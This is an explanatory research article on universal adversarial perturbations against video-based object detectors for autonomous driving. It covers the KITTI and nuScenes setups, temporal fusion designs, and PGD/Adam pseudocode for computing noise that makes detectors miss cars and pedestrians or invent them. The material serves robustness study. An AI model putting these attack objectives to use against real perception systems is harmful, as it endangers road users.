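# Robustness of video-based object detectors to universal adversarial perturbations

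## Object detection, universal perturbations and the driving datasets

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a box around each object in it, with a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use these networks to find other road users. Most detectors work on one image at a time. A video-based detector takes several successive frames and combines them inside the network before it predicts, which gives it some information about motion and about objects that are briefly hidden.

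A universal adversarial perturbation is a faint noise pattern or small patch that an attacker computes once and then applies to every image a network receives, to make the network miss objects or report objects that are not there. By 2021 researchers had shown that such perturbations work against networks that process single images. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues, 2022) seems to be the first study to test whether a few frames of history help a detector resist them. It reports attacks on a four-frame detector using two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The detector follows a design from *Temporal Feature Networks for CNN based Object Detection* (Weber, Wald and Zöllner, 2021).

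### Boxes, confidence and average precision

A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects. The network of Weber and colleagues outputs 4,608 boxes for every prediction, each with four numbers for its position and size, a confidence score and a certainty for each class. A KITTI image shows at most 15 cars and 30 pedestrians, so nearly all of those boxes must be removed. A confidence threshold removes the boxes with low scores. Where several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and removes the others that overlap it too much.

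Evaluators score the remaining detections by comparing them with boxes drawn by human annotators. The usual rules come from PASCAL VOC, a series of recognition contests that ended in 2012 and whose organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, later wrote a retrospective. Under these rules, the overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, and a detection is correct if the overlap exceeds 50%. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, a predicted box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right shares 4,000 of the 6,000 square pixels that the two cover together. The overlap is 67%, so the detection is correct. If the predicted box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the overlap drops to 43% and the detection is false. Duplicates also count as errors, so five boxes on one car count as one correct detection and four false ones.

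Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the true objects that it finds. Both depend on where one sets the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) avoids the choice by going through all thresholds in turn. Suppose a tiny test set contains four cars and the detector outputs five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
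|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.40 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.10 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. The rules that PASCAL VOC adopted in 2010 set the precision at each recall level to the highest precision the detector reaches at that level or any higher one. The first two cars then contribute 1/4 × 1 each, the third contributes 1/4 × 3/4, and the fourth, which the detector never finds, contributes nothing. The AP is therefore 0.6875, or about 69%.

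An attacker can lower this AP in two ways. If the attack pushes the two most confident correct boxes below the threshold, AP falls to 12.5%. It falls to 16% if the attack leaves all five boxes alone but adds ten phantom cars with confidence 0.99. AP alone does not show whether a car would drive into something it missed or brake for something that isn't there.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. On KITTI, the undefended two-class detector of Pavlitskaya and colleagues reaches an AP of 73.21% for cars and 28.65% for pedestrians, so its mAP is 50.93%. An attack that erased every pedestrian and left the cars untouched would lower the mAP by only 14 points. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compute their scores with the VOC implementation and a very permissive confidence threshold of 0.01. A driving system would presumably act only on boxes with much higher confidence.

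### Noise, patches and the pixel budget

Someone who knows a network's weights can often make its output badly wrong by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, written δ, and the network receives *x* + δ instead of the original image *x*. A budget ε limits how far each pixel value may move in either direction. Digital images usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 5/255 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 115 to 125. Pavlitskaya and colleagues use budgets of 5/255 and 10/255, about 2% and 4% of the full range.

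Mathematicians write this condition as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) contrasts this measure with two others, the number of changed pixels and the Euclidean distance between the two images. The condition does not limit how many pixels change, and adversarial noise of this kind typically spreads over the whole image.

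An adversarial patch is limited in area instead, so the attacker changes only a small region but can set its pixels to any values. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed such a patch as a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. An image classifier's top label changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. People can see the sticker but may not guess its purpose.

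A noise attack requires control over every pixel that reaches the network. *DPatch* (2018), which presents an early patch attack on detectors, describes this as hardly feasible against the cameras of autonomous vehicles. An attacker would more plausibly add the noise to the data after the camera has recorded it. A patch, however, can be placed in the scene. The patch that Pavlitskaya and colleagues use measures 71 by 71 pixels, about 1% of the image.

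The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update for a single image as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

*x*ᵗ is the perturbed image after *t* steps, θ is the network's weights, and *y* is the correct answer, which for a detector is the true boxes and their classes. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from *y*. Its gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. *S* is the set of allowed perturbations, here those within the budget, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the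 edge of the budget. With ε = 5/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value whose gradient always has the same sign reaches the edge after five steps and stays there.

Ordinary training, by contrast, holds the images fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), amounts to a single PGD step of size ε.

PGD can miss the worst-case perturbation because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and the attack can get stuck on a lower one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence for the small image classifiers they studied, but applying it to detectors on large road scenes is an extrapolation. A failed PGD attack on such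 a detector is weaker evidence of safety than a successful one is of vulnerability.

### One perturbation for every input

PGD in this form yields a δ for one image, and the attacker has to start again for the next. The idea of a single δ for nearly all images comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They worked with classifiers, and they required that δ stay below a size limit and change the predicted label on at least a chosen share of natural images. A detector has no single label to change, so it is easier to define universality by the average loss over a dataset of *N* inputs:

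$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i)$$

The same δ appears in every term of the sum. For a video-based detector, each *x*ᵢ is a short sequence of frames. For a patch, the maximum is taken over the free pixels inside the patch, with no limit on how much they can change.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a δ small enough to look harmless for each of six well-known classifiers. With pixel changes limited to 10 on the 0–255 scale, these patterns changed the label of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 images not used to compute them. For one network, a pattern computed from just 500 images fooled it on more than 30% of new ones. The patterns also worked across networks, and the one computed for the VGG-19 classifier fooled each of the other five more than half the time. After the researchers retrained the most vulnerable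 network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, a newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

Teli and Oh call universal attacks a much stronger class than image-specific ones. In one sense this is backwards. With the same budget, a separate perturbation for each input does at least as much damage on average as any shared one:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ \max_{\delta_i} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

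An attacker who can choose a different δ for each input could use the same one every time, but tailoring it to the input usually works better. A detector that withstands all per-input perturbations of a given size therefore also withstands all universal ones of that size, but one that withstands every universal perturbation may still fail against per-input ones.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) explain why universal perturbations suit attacks on live video. A per-input attack would have to run its whole optimisation between one frame and the next, at ten frames per second or more. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation beforehand, without the live frames, and apply it with one addition per pixel. They assume an attacker who intercepts the video stream or has planted malware in front of the network. Their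 targets were networks that classify human actions, and they caused misclassification rates above 80% for the actions they chose. The network cuts the stream into clips of 16 frames, and the attacker cannot tell where a clip begins, so a perturbation that varies from frame to frame may be misaligned with the clips. Using the same pattern in every frame avoids this problem, and it worked well on some of their videos but not all.

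Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, add that separate noise for each frame tends to flicker, which makes it easier to notice. They optimise a single perturbation δ for the average loss over the frames of a clip. They attack Mask R-CNN, an image detector, frame by frame, so their experiments test whether one perturbation works across frames, but not whether it works against a detector that uses information from earlier frames.

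All these methods need the gradient of the loss, which an attacker can compute exactly only with the network's weights. Attacks that assume access to the weights are called white-box attacks; in a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most send queries to the network. Pavlitskaya and colleagues work in the white-box setting throughout. Evaluators choose this setting because it gives the attacker more knowledge than most real attackers would have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, cites Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which states that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, but the reverse may not be true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*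 (2025) gives the related reason that the white-box setting permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. However, a successful white-box attack shows only that a harmful pattern exists. Whether someone without the weights could find it depends on how well patterns transfer from other networks.

### KITTI and nuScenes

*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, introduced KITTI, a dataset recorded from a station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. Its *Object Detection Evaluation* provides 7,481 training images, and since June 2014 KITTI has also supplied the three frames before each image. Pavlitskaya and colleagues kept only the images with all three preceding frames and split them almost evenly between training and validation. Weber and colleagues had trained on 6,000 images, so the two groups' scores are not comparable.

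nuScenes is larger and more varied. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from drives in Boston and Singapore, some of them at night or in rain, and labelled two frames per second. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation, and cut each into overlapping runs of four labelled frames. To enlarge the training set they added footage from the rear camera in reverse order, and mirrored images left to right. Mirroring does little harm here, since Singapore drives on the left anyway.

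| | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels, after resizing | 1224 × 370 | 1024 × 576 |
| Four-frame training sequences | 3,689 | 52,060 |
| Sequences for computing attacks on nuScenes (no mirrored images) | – | 26,030 |
| Four-frame validation sequences | 3,754 | 5,569 |

On both datasets, the detector predicts boxes only for the last frame. Pavlitskaya and colleagues say the frames are 500 milliseconds apart, which fits nuScenes but is harder to reconcile with KITTI, whose cameras recorded ten frames per second. If the three extra frames directly precede the labelled one, the detector's input spans 0.3 seconds on KITTI, compared with 1.5 seconds on nuScenes.

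The experiments use two classes, and some detectors learn only cars while others learn both. On nuScenes, "pedestrian" merges adults, children, construction workers, police officers, strollers and wheelchairs, while "car" excludes buses, trucks and motorcycles. There are about 108,000 annotations for cars and 48,000 for pedestrians, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues attribute the poor pedestrian scores to this imbalance. On nuScenes, the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-class detector also does worse on cars. The car-only detector reaches an AP of 73.20%, while the two-class detector reaches an mAP of 27.55%. Since mAP is the mean of the two APs, the two-class detector's AP for cars can be at most 55.1%, which is 18 points lower. Its robustness is therefore measured from a low baseline. These figures also cannot be compared with published nuScenes rankings, because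 Caesar and colleagues match detections by the distance between object centres on the ground, not by the overlap of boxes in the image.

It is unclear whether a detector that receives four frames can resist a single fixed pattern of noise. If the noise hides a car in the last frame, the network may recover the car from the three earlier frames, where it appears at slightly different places. But the pattern stays on the same pixels while traffic moves across the image, so a network that has learned to rely on what persists between frames might give the pattern the most weight.

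## How a detector combines several frames

A single frame often shows an object badly. *Object-aware Feature Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists motion blur, poor focus and occlusion among the difficulties of detection in video. A cyclist half hidden behind a van may have been in full view a second earlier. A single frame also gives very little information about speed.

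In *Flow-Guided Feature Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (2017), Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when objects move fast. They ran a strong image detector on ImageNet VID, a collection of short clips with 30 kinds of object, and grouped the objects by how far their boxes shifted within ten frames. The mAP was 82.4% for slow objects and 51.4% for fast ones. Large objects also became much harder to detect when they moved fast, so size doesn't explain the gap.

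### Detection frame by frame

The simplest way to detect objects in a video is to run an image detector on every frame separately. Many papers also call this video detection, and the attack on Mask R-CNN by Jacob and colleagues targets this kind of detector. No information passes between frames, so earlier frames cannot help the detector resist an attack, and a perturbation in them cannot change the boxes in the current frame.

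Some systems link boxes across frames after the image detector has finished. Seq-NMS, for example, joins overlapping boxes in consecutive frames into a chain and gives every box in the chain the average confidence. If a car's boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, all four become 0.7. A perturbed frame can therefore affect its neighbours, mainly by changing their confidence scores. Zhu and colleagues found that Seq-NMS raised the image detector's mAP on clean video from 73.4% to 76.8%, slightly above the score of their own, much more complex network without Seq-NMS.

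In temporal fusion, the detector combines features from several frames inside the network, before it predicts any boxes. Features are the numbers that a network's inner layers compute at each position of an image. *Beyond Boxes* (2024) describes how researchers moved from linking boxes to combining the features of whole frames, then of regions likely to contain objects, and most recently of the objects' exact outlines. The temporal feature network of Weber and colleagues combines the features of whole frames.

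### Four frames through the temporal feature network

The network may, for example, receive four camera images taken 400 milliseconds apart, spanning 1.2 seconds. Each image first passes through its own stem, a short stack of convolution layers. A convolution slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at every position. Weber and colleagues copied the stem from DSOD, an image detector that engineers can train from scratch. Most detectors start from weights learned on a large set of single photographs, but no such weights existed for filters that extend over time.

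The four stems share their weights, so if an attacker adds the same noise to all four images, the noise passes through the same filters each time and affects the same positions in all four sets of features.

The network then stacks the four sets along a time axis and passes them to a 3D dense block, where information from different frames starts to mix. Each layer in a dense block receives the outputs of all the layers before it. In a 3D block, the filters also extend over time, so a 3 × 3 image filter becomes a 3 × 3 × 3 filter, which combines a small neighbourhood in one frame with the same neighbourhood in the frames before and after it. Filler values at both ends of the sequence keep the number of time steps at four. After one such layer, the features at the last time step depend on the third and fourth images, and after three layers they depend on all four.

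A transition block follows each dense block. It halves the height and width of the features, except at the end of the network, and leaves the time axis alone. Shortening the time axis is the job of the temporal fusion blocks, which reduce the four time steps to one. Weber and colleagues tried several designs:

- A convolution over time at a single position, which can register that something changed there but not where it moved.
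- A convolution over time and a neighbourhood of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 positions, which can represent movement but needs 9 or 25 times as many weights.
- An Inception block, which runs filters of several sizes and a pooling operation in parallel.
- Max or mean pooling, which keeps the largest or the average value over time and a small neighbourhood, and has no weights to learn.

The choice could matter under attack, because max pooling over time should make it harder to hide a car by changing one frame than to make the detector report one that isn't there. Suppose a feature that indicates a car has the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 in the four frames, so max pooling gives 0.9. Lowering one value to zero leaves the output at 0.9, because at least one other frame still has that value, but raising one value to 5 raises the output to 5. This holds strictly only if earlier layers have kept the frames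 separate, and the 3D dense blocks have already mixed them.

Once a single time step remains, an ordinary 2D convolution predicts the boxes. It works on a grid of 32 × 18 cells with eight template boxes per cell, which gives the 4,608 boxes mentioned earlier. The network predicts each box as a correction to its template's position and size. Weber and colleagues made the templates by clustering the boxes in their training data, so some are upright like pedestrians and others are wide like cars.

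All of these boxes belong to the last frame, so the three earlier frames affect them only through the features that reach the final layer. An attacker who knows the weights can exploit this effect by computing the gradient of the loss back through the fusion blocks and stems to the pixels of every frame.

### Early and late fusion

Slow fusion, which Weber and colleagues adopted from video classification, shortens the time axis in stages rather than merging all frames at the very start or very end of the network. The fusion blocks sit near the beginning of the network in their early version and near the end in their late version. The late version leaves more layers that can process the frames as a sequence, but it takes more memory because the network has to store several sets of features for longer.

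KITTI grades objects as easy, medium or hard, depending on how large they appear and how much of them is hidden or cut off. The scores below are AP in percent for the three grades, on 1,481 validation images.

| Frames | Late fusion (easy / medium / hard) | Early fusion (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1 / 82.7 / 74.2 | 86.5 / 85.2 / 77.5 |
| 4 | 93.2 / 88.7 / 79.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 / 77.6 |
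| 6 | 83.5 / 81.6 / 73.1 | 86.1 / 82.6 / 75.0 |

Going from two frames to four hardly changes the score of early fusion but adds 9 points to that of late fusion on easy objects. Scores drop at six frames, but Weber and colleagues also gave the six-frame networks fewer parameters and made them reduce the image resolution earlier, because they did not otherwise fit into the graphics card's 11 gigabytes of memory. It is therefore unclear from the table how much of the drop, if any, comes from the longer sequence.

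The time between frames mattered less. Late fusion over four frames reached an mAP of 89.2% with frames 200 milliseconds apart, 89.3% at 400 milliseconds and 86.3% at 800.

In a separate series, where the dense blocks had no filters extending over time, results varied widely between fusion blocks. On easy objects, the better of two Inception designs reached 85.3%, the convolution at a single position 85.0%, and max pooling only 19.4%. Yet when the dense blocks had 3D filters, max pooling gave the best network of all, with 93.9%. Weber and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps pooling blurs together objects that have moved between frames, and the 3D filters learn to compensate before the pooling. A lack of motion information can't be the whole reason for the 19.4%, since a network that receives only one frame also lacks it and does far better.

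### What the history adds on KITTI

The fairest test compares each four-frame network with a single-frame network of almost the same design, in which 2D versions replace the 3D dense and fusion blocks. Weber and colleagues did this for two kinds of fusion block:

| Fusion block | Frames | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 4 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 82.4 |
| Inception | 1 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 79.2 |
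| Max pooling | 4 | 93.9 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Max pooling | 1 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 82.4 |

With Inception blocks, using earlier frames adds between 2.3 and 3.2 points. With max pooling, it adds 2.6 points on easy objects and 0.6 on hard ones, but the single-frame network is slightly ahead on medium objects. The small gain on hard objects is surprising, because they are often partly hidden and should benefit most from earlier frames. The paper's conclusion that its best network "clearly outperformed" the single-frame version is too strong for these figures. The single-frame network with max pooling also beats the four-frame network with Inception blocks on easy and medium objects, and equals it on hard ones.

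In an earlier comparison in the same paper, Weber and colleagues report gains of 13 to 15 for late fusion and 9 to 11 for early fusion, without saying whether these are points or percent. The smaller gains in the final comparison are more credible because the designs there match closely. They are still uncertain, since Weber and colleagues give one score per network and no spread over repeated training runs. Results also vary considerably between series of experiments. A four-frame network with late fusion and no 3D dense blocks scores 93.2% on easy objects in the series on sequence length, but at most 85.3% in the series on fusion blocks, where they adjusted the number of filters to equalise parameter counts.

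On clean images, the temporal feature network detects objects well and probably benefits a little from earlier frames. It could presumably do quite well by relying mostly on the last frame. We cannot determine from its scores on clean images alone how much the trained network does this, which affects its robustness.

### Following the motion, or looking for similar objects

The temporal feature network has to learn from its training data how objects move between frames. The network of Zhu and colleagues, known as FGFA, estimates the movement explicitly. It computes features for the current frame *i* and for the ten frames on either side of it. A second network estimates the optical flow, which is the displacement of each point between two frames, and FGFA uses it to shift the features of each neighbouring frame *j* to where the objects are in frame *i*. It then takes a weighted average at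 each position *p*:

$$\bar f_i(p) = \sum_{j=i-10}^{i+10} w_{j\to i}(p)\, f_{j\to i}(p)$$

Here *f*ⱼ→ᵢ stands for the shifted features and *w*ⱼ→ᵢ for their weight, which increases with their similarity to the current frame's features. The weights at each position sum to one. The detector then predicts bounding boxes from the averaged features.

The shifting and weighting are essential. Averaging without either lowered the mAP from 73.4% to 72.0%, and from 51.4% to 44.6% for fast objects. Adding the weights raised the mAP to 74.3%, and then adding optical flow raised it to 76.3%, with 57.6% for fast objects. FGFA uses ten future frames, so a car using it would have to wait at least a third of a second to detect anything.

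A perturbed past frame can affect FGFA's current prediction in three ways. It changes the features that enter the average, it can corrupt the optical flow so that correct features land in the wrong place, and it can alter the weights. The weights offer some protection. Zhu and colleagues compute them by exponentiating and normalising cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so with 21 frames no single neighbouring frame can receive more than about 22% of the weight at any position. But cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a feature vector, not its length. An attacker who makes one frame's features very large and points them in a plausible direction could still dominate the average.

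*Sequence Level Semantics Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces SELSA, a method that treats a video as an unordered collection of frames and does not use motion. A first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, both in the current frame and in frames drawn at random from the whole video. SELSA then compares the features of each region in the current frame with those of all the other regions, and replaces that region's features with an average weighted towards similar regions. The features of a blurred dog can therefore include information from a sharp view of the same dog, or of another dog, many seconds away.

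Combining 21 frames per prediction in this way raised the mAP on ImageNet VID from 73.6% to 80.3%. Much of the gain came from using more varied frames. The mAP was 77.0% with 21 consecutive frames, 79.4% with every tenth frame, and 80.3% with random frames from the whole video.

In SELSA, a perturbed frame from anywhere in the sample can affect the current prediction if it contains regions whose features resemble those of the current object. SELSA measures similarity with a learned product that has no upper limit, unlike FGFA's cosine, so one region can in principle take almost all of the weight. Combining features can cause errors even without an attacker. Geng and colleagues show a frame in which an attention-based detector of this kind recognises a bus correctly before adding features from other regions, but labels it a car afterwards.

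Later detectors still combine features across frames, which the survey *Few-Shot Learning in Video and 3D Object Detection* (2025) calls a key technique. *Practical Video Object Detection via Feature Selection and Aggregation* (2024) first selects promising regions, then uses their confidence scores to guide the weighting.

### Remembering a map seen from above

Since 2022, many detectors for driving have instead combined frames in a bird's-eye view (BEV). A BEV detector turns the images from all the cameras around a car into one grid of features seen from above, and finds 3D boxes in it. Frames are easier to combine in this grid because the car measures how far it has driven and turned. The detector can use these measurements to align the old grid with the new one, so that parked cars and buildings appear in the same place in both.

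*BEVDet4D* (Huang and Huang, 2022) keeps the grid from one previous frame, aligns it with the current one and concatenates their features. Without the alignment, adding the previous frame made the detector worse than its single-frame version. Combining the grids before the main BEV layers raised the overall score from 39.2% to as much as 45.3%, compared with 39.4% when they were combined after those layers. The layers after the fusion evidently have to learn how to compare the two grids.

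*BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) uses laser measurements during training to improve the detector's distance estimates. It also describes a version with several frames, which aligns each frame's features to the car's current position and joins the resulting grids. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) call this version BEVDepth4D and test it with the current frame and one recent frame. *BEVStereo++* (2023) uses four frames, combining image features within two pairs of adjacent frames and then combining the pairs' grids.

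BEVFormer (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) works more like a running memory. It stores a grid of 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide. When new images arrive, the detector aligns the stored grid with the car's new position. Each cell of the new grid then gathers information from nearby cells of the old one, using a learned attention mechanism that selects locations and weights the information from each. Next, the cell gathers information from the current camera images. The detector repeats these steps in six layers, predicts the objects' bounding boxes and saves the finished grid for the next frame.

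The usual overall score for these detectors on nuScenes is the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_k)\big)\Big]$$

The five errors *e*ₖ measure mistakes in each detected object's position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a car is parked). BEVFormer's memory raised the NDS from 44.8% to 51.7%. About 4.1 of these 6.9 points come from better velocity estimates and 2.1 from mAP, which rose from 37.5% to 41.6%. Similarly, the small version of BEVDet4D gained 8.4 points of NDS but 2.6 points of mAP, and BEVDepth gained 7.5 and 0.8. History mainly helps these detectors judge how fast objects are moving, and helps them less in finding objects. Mostly hidden objects are an exception, at least for BEVFormer, whose memory raised recall by more than 6 points for objects that were at most 40% visible.

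The designs differ in how long a perturbed frame can affect predictions. BEVDet4D stores the previous grid as it was before fusion, so a perturbed frame can influence only its own prediction and that of one later frame that uses it as history. In BEVFormer, each saved grid already contains information from the one before it, so a perturbation can pass from grid to grid with no fixed limit. This is why Xie and colleagues point out that attacks on earlier frames can affect its current predictions. The perturbation's influence may fade as new images come in. BEVFormer's NDS rose as its training sequences lengthened to four frames and was the same with five, which suggests that on clean video the detector gains little from frames older than about two seconds.

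## Computing one noise pattern that works on every sequence

To find out whether four frames of history protect the temporal feature network, Pavlitskaya and colleagues computed one noise pattern for each trained detector and budget, and added it to every sequence. Standard PGD changes an image. Their version leaves the images alone and changes a mask, an array of numbers that the attacker adds to each input. In pseudocode, it looks roughly like this:

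```
δ ← small random values
repeat 100 times (epochs):
    for each batch of training sequences x:
        g ← gradient, with respect to δ, of the
            average loss L(θ, x + δ, ∅) over the batch
        δ ← δ − Adam step computed from g
        δ ← clip every value to between −ε and +ε
return δ
```

The symbol ∅ is the empty label, meaning that no objects are present. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe the procedure in prose and give neither the batch size nor the step size. The loop over batches follows *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018), which sets out an algorithm of this kind for image classifiers.

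Computing the pattern on batches of sequences makes it universal. Because the average loss over the whole training set takes a lot of computation, the attacker draws a new sample of inputs for each step, a variant of PGD that *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes. If brightening a pixel hides cars in one sequence but reveals them in another, the two gradients largely cancel, while changes that help the attack on most sequences add up.

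Pavlitskaya and colleagues write that they add the mask to each input image, which suggests that the four frames of a sequence share one mask, but they never state this outright for the universal attack. On KITTI, a shared mask has 1224 × 370 × 3 values, or about 1.4 million, and four separate masks would have about 5.4 million. Separate masks would give the attacker at least as much power, since the attacker could make all four equal. Separate masks could also imitate motion, for example with a faint shape that moves to the right from frame to frame, which a shared mask cannot do.

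### Unsigned steps and Adam

Pavlitskaya and colleagues use the gradient's actual values, and not only their signs as in standard PGD. Their reason is that pixels with a strong effect on the prediction can then change much more than unimportant ones. This would be true if they simply subtracted a multiple of the gradient, but they pass it to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each value separately:

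$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\eta}$$

Here *m̂* is a running average of the recent gradients for that value, *v̂* is a running average of their squares, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is 0.001 at every step, *m̂* and √*v̂* are both 0.001, so the step is α, the same as if the gradient were always 1. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, *m̂* stays close to zero and the pixel's value hardly changes. Without the running averages, Adam also uses only the sign of the gradient, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

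Adam therefore removes most of the difference between strong and weak pixels that the unsigned gradient was supposed to preserve. Instead, it moves a pixel furthest when its gradient points the same way across sequences, which may well be more useful for a universal attack.

Shafahi and colleagues compared several kinds of step in a universal attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. The classifier was right on 95.2% of clean test images. A pattern with a budget of 8/255 lowered this to 42.56% with plain unsigned steps, 13.08% with added momentum (a running average of past gradients), 13.30% with Adam and 13.79% with signed steps. Adam and signed steps also converged faster and were less sensitive to the choice of step size. Dropping the sign therefore probably did not weaken Pavlitskaya and colleagues' attack, provided that they kept Adam.

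For per-input attacks, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, attribute much of the reason plain unsigned steps usually do worse than signed ones to clipping. When a value crosses the edge of the budget, clipping discards how far it went, which is information unsigned steps are meant to keep. They attacked a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, again with a budget of 8/255. After one step, unsigned steps had lowered its accuracy further than signed steps, to 58.74% against 65.51%. After seven, they were slightly less effective, at 44.54% against 43.19%. By then, signed steps had pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the edge of the budget, and unsigned steps 59.1%. When they stored an unclipped copy of the perturbation and clipped it only to compute the loss, unsigned steps lowered the accuracy to 42.88%. The pseudocode above clips after every step, as standard PGD does.

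The remaining departures from standard PGD concern speed. The mask starts from Xavier initialisation, a rule for choosing a network's random starting weights, while standard PGD starts from the original image or a random point within the budget. The attack also runs for much longer. An attacker who perturbs a single image may need only ten steps, but 100 epochs on nuScenes mean passing 2.6 million sequences through the detector, although the attacker has to do this only once.

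### Hiding objects or inventing them

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried two objectives, and the pseudocode contains the second. The first was the usual universal objective, which maximises the average of *L*(θ, *x*ᵢ + δ, *y*ᵢ) within the budget, where *y*ᵢ contains the true boxes of sequence *i*. Noise computed this way made the detector report objects that did not exist. They concluded that maximising the loss apparently favours adding features that resemble objects over hiding real ones.

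The number of empty boxes may explain this. The paper does not write out its detector's loss, but the detector's last layers resemble those of YOLOv2, an image detector. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a loss for YOLOv2's successor, YOLOv3. It includes −ln *C* for each box that should contain an object and −ln(1 − *C*) for each box that should be empty, where *C* is the box's confidence. Suppose the image shows ten cars and the detector outputs 4,608 boxes, of which ten are responsible for the cars. Hiding a car by lowering its confidence from 0.99 to 0.01 raises the loss by about 4.6, and so does inventing a car by raising an empty box's confidence from 0.01 to 0.99. Hiding all ten cars would therefore raise the loss by about 46, while inventing cars in all the empty boxes would raise it by more than 21,000. Detectors often give empty boxes a lower weight in training, but even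 at a weight of one tenth, the invented cars would add more than 2,100.

Shafahi and colleagues faced a related problem with classifiers. The loss has no upper limit, so a pattern could in principle maximise the average loss by making the classifier extremely wrong on a single image. To prevent this, they capped the loss for each image. A cap would probably not have solved the problem here, because the detector can report nonexistent cars in every image.

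Pavlitskaya and colleagues switched to the empty-label attack, which lowers the loss for an answer without any objects:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,\varnothing)$$

In the YOLOv3 loss, the terms for position, size and class apply only to boxes that should contain an object. With an empty label, these terms disappear and each box contributes only −ln(1 − *C*), where *C* is its confidence. The gradient with respect to the box's raw score, which the network converts into the confidence, is *C*. A car detected with a confidence of 0.9 therefore produces a gradient 90 times as large as a background box at 0.01, so the attack concentrates on whatever the detector still finds. The attacker also doesn't need annotated images, because the loss no longer depends on the true boxes.

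The change worked. Pavlitskaya and colleagues show an example from nuScenes in which noise with a budget of 5/255 suppresses all objects.

Research on image detectors had already separated the two effects. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines two attacks that use the part of the loss that concerns whether an object exists, with an empty label. The vanishing attack lowers this loss to make objects disappear, and the fabrication attack raises it to fill the image with false ones. *TOG*, by the same group, produces false objects by raising the whole loss, with the detector's own detections on the clean image as the label. This objective is nearly the same as the first one used by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, but with detections in place of annotations.

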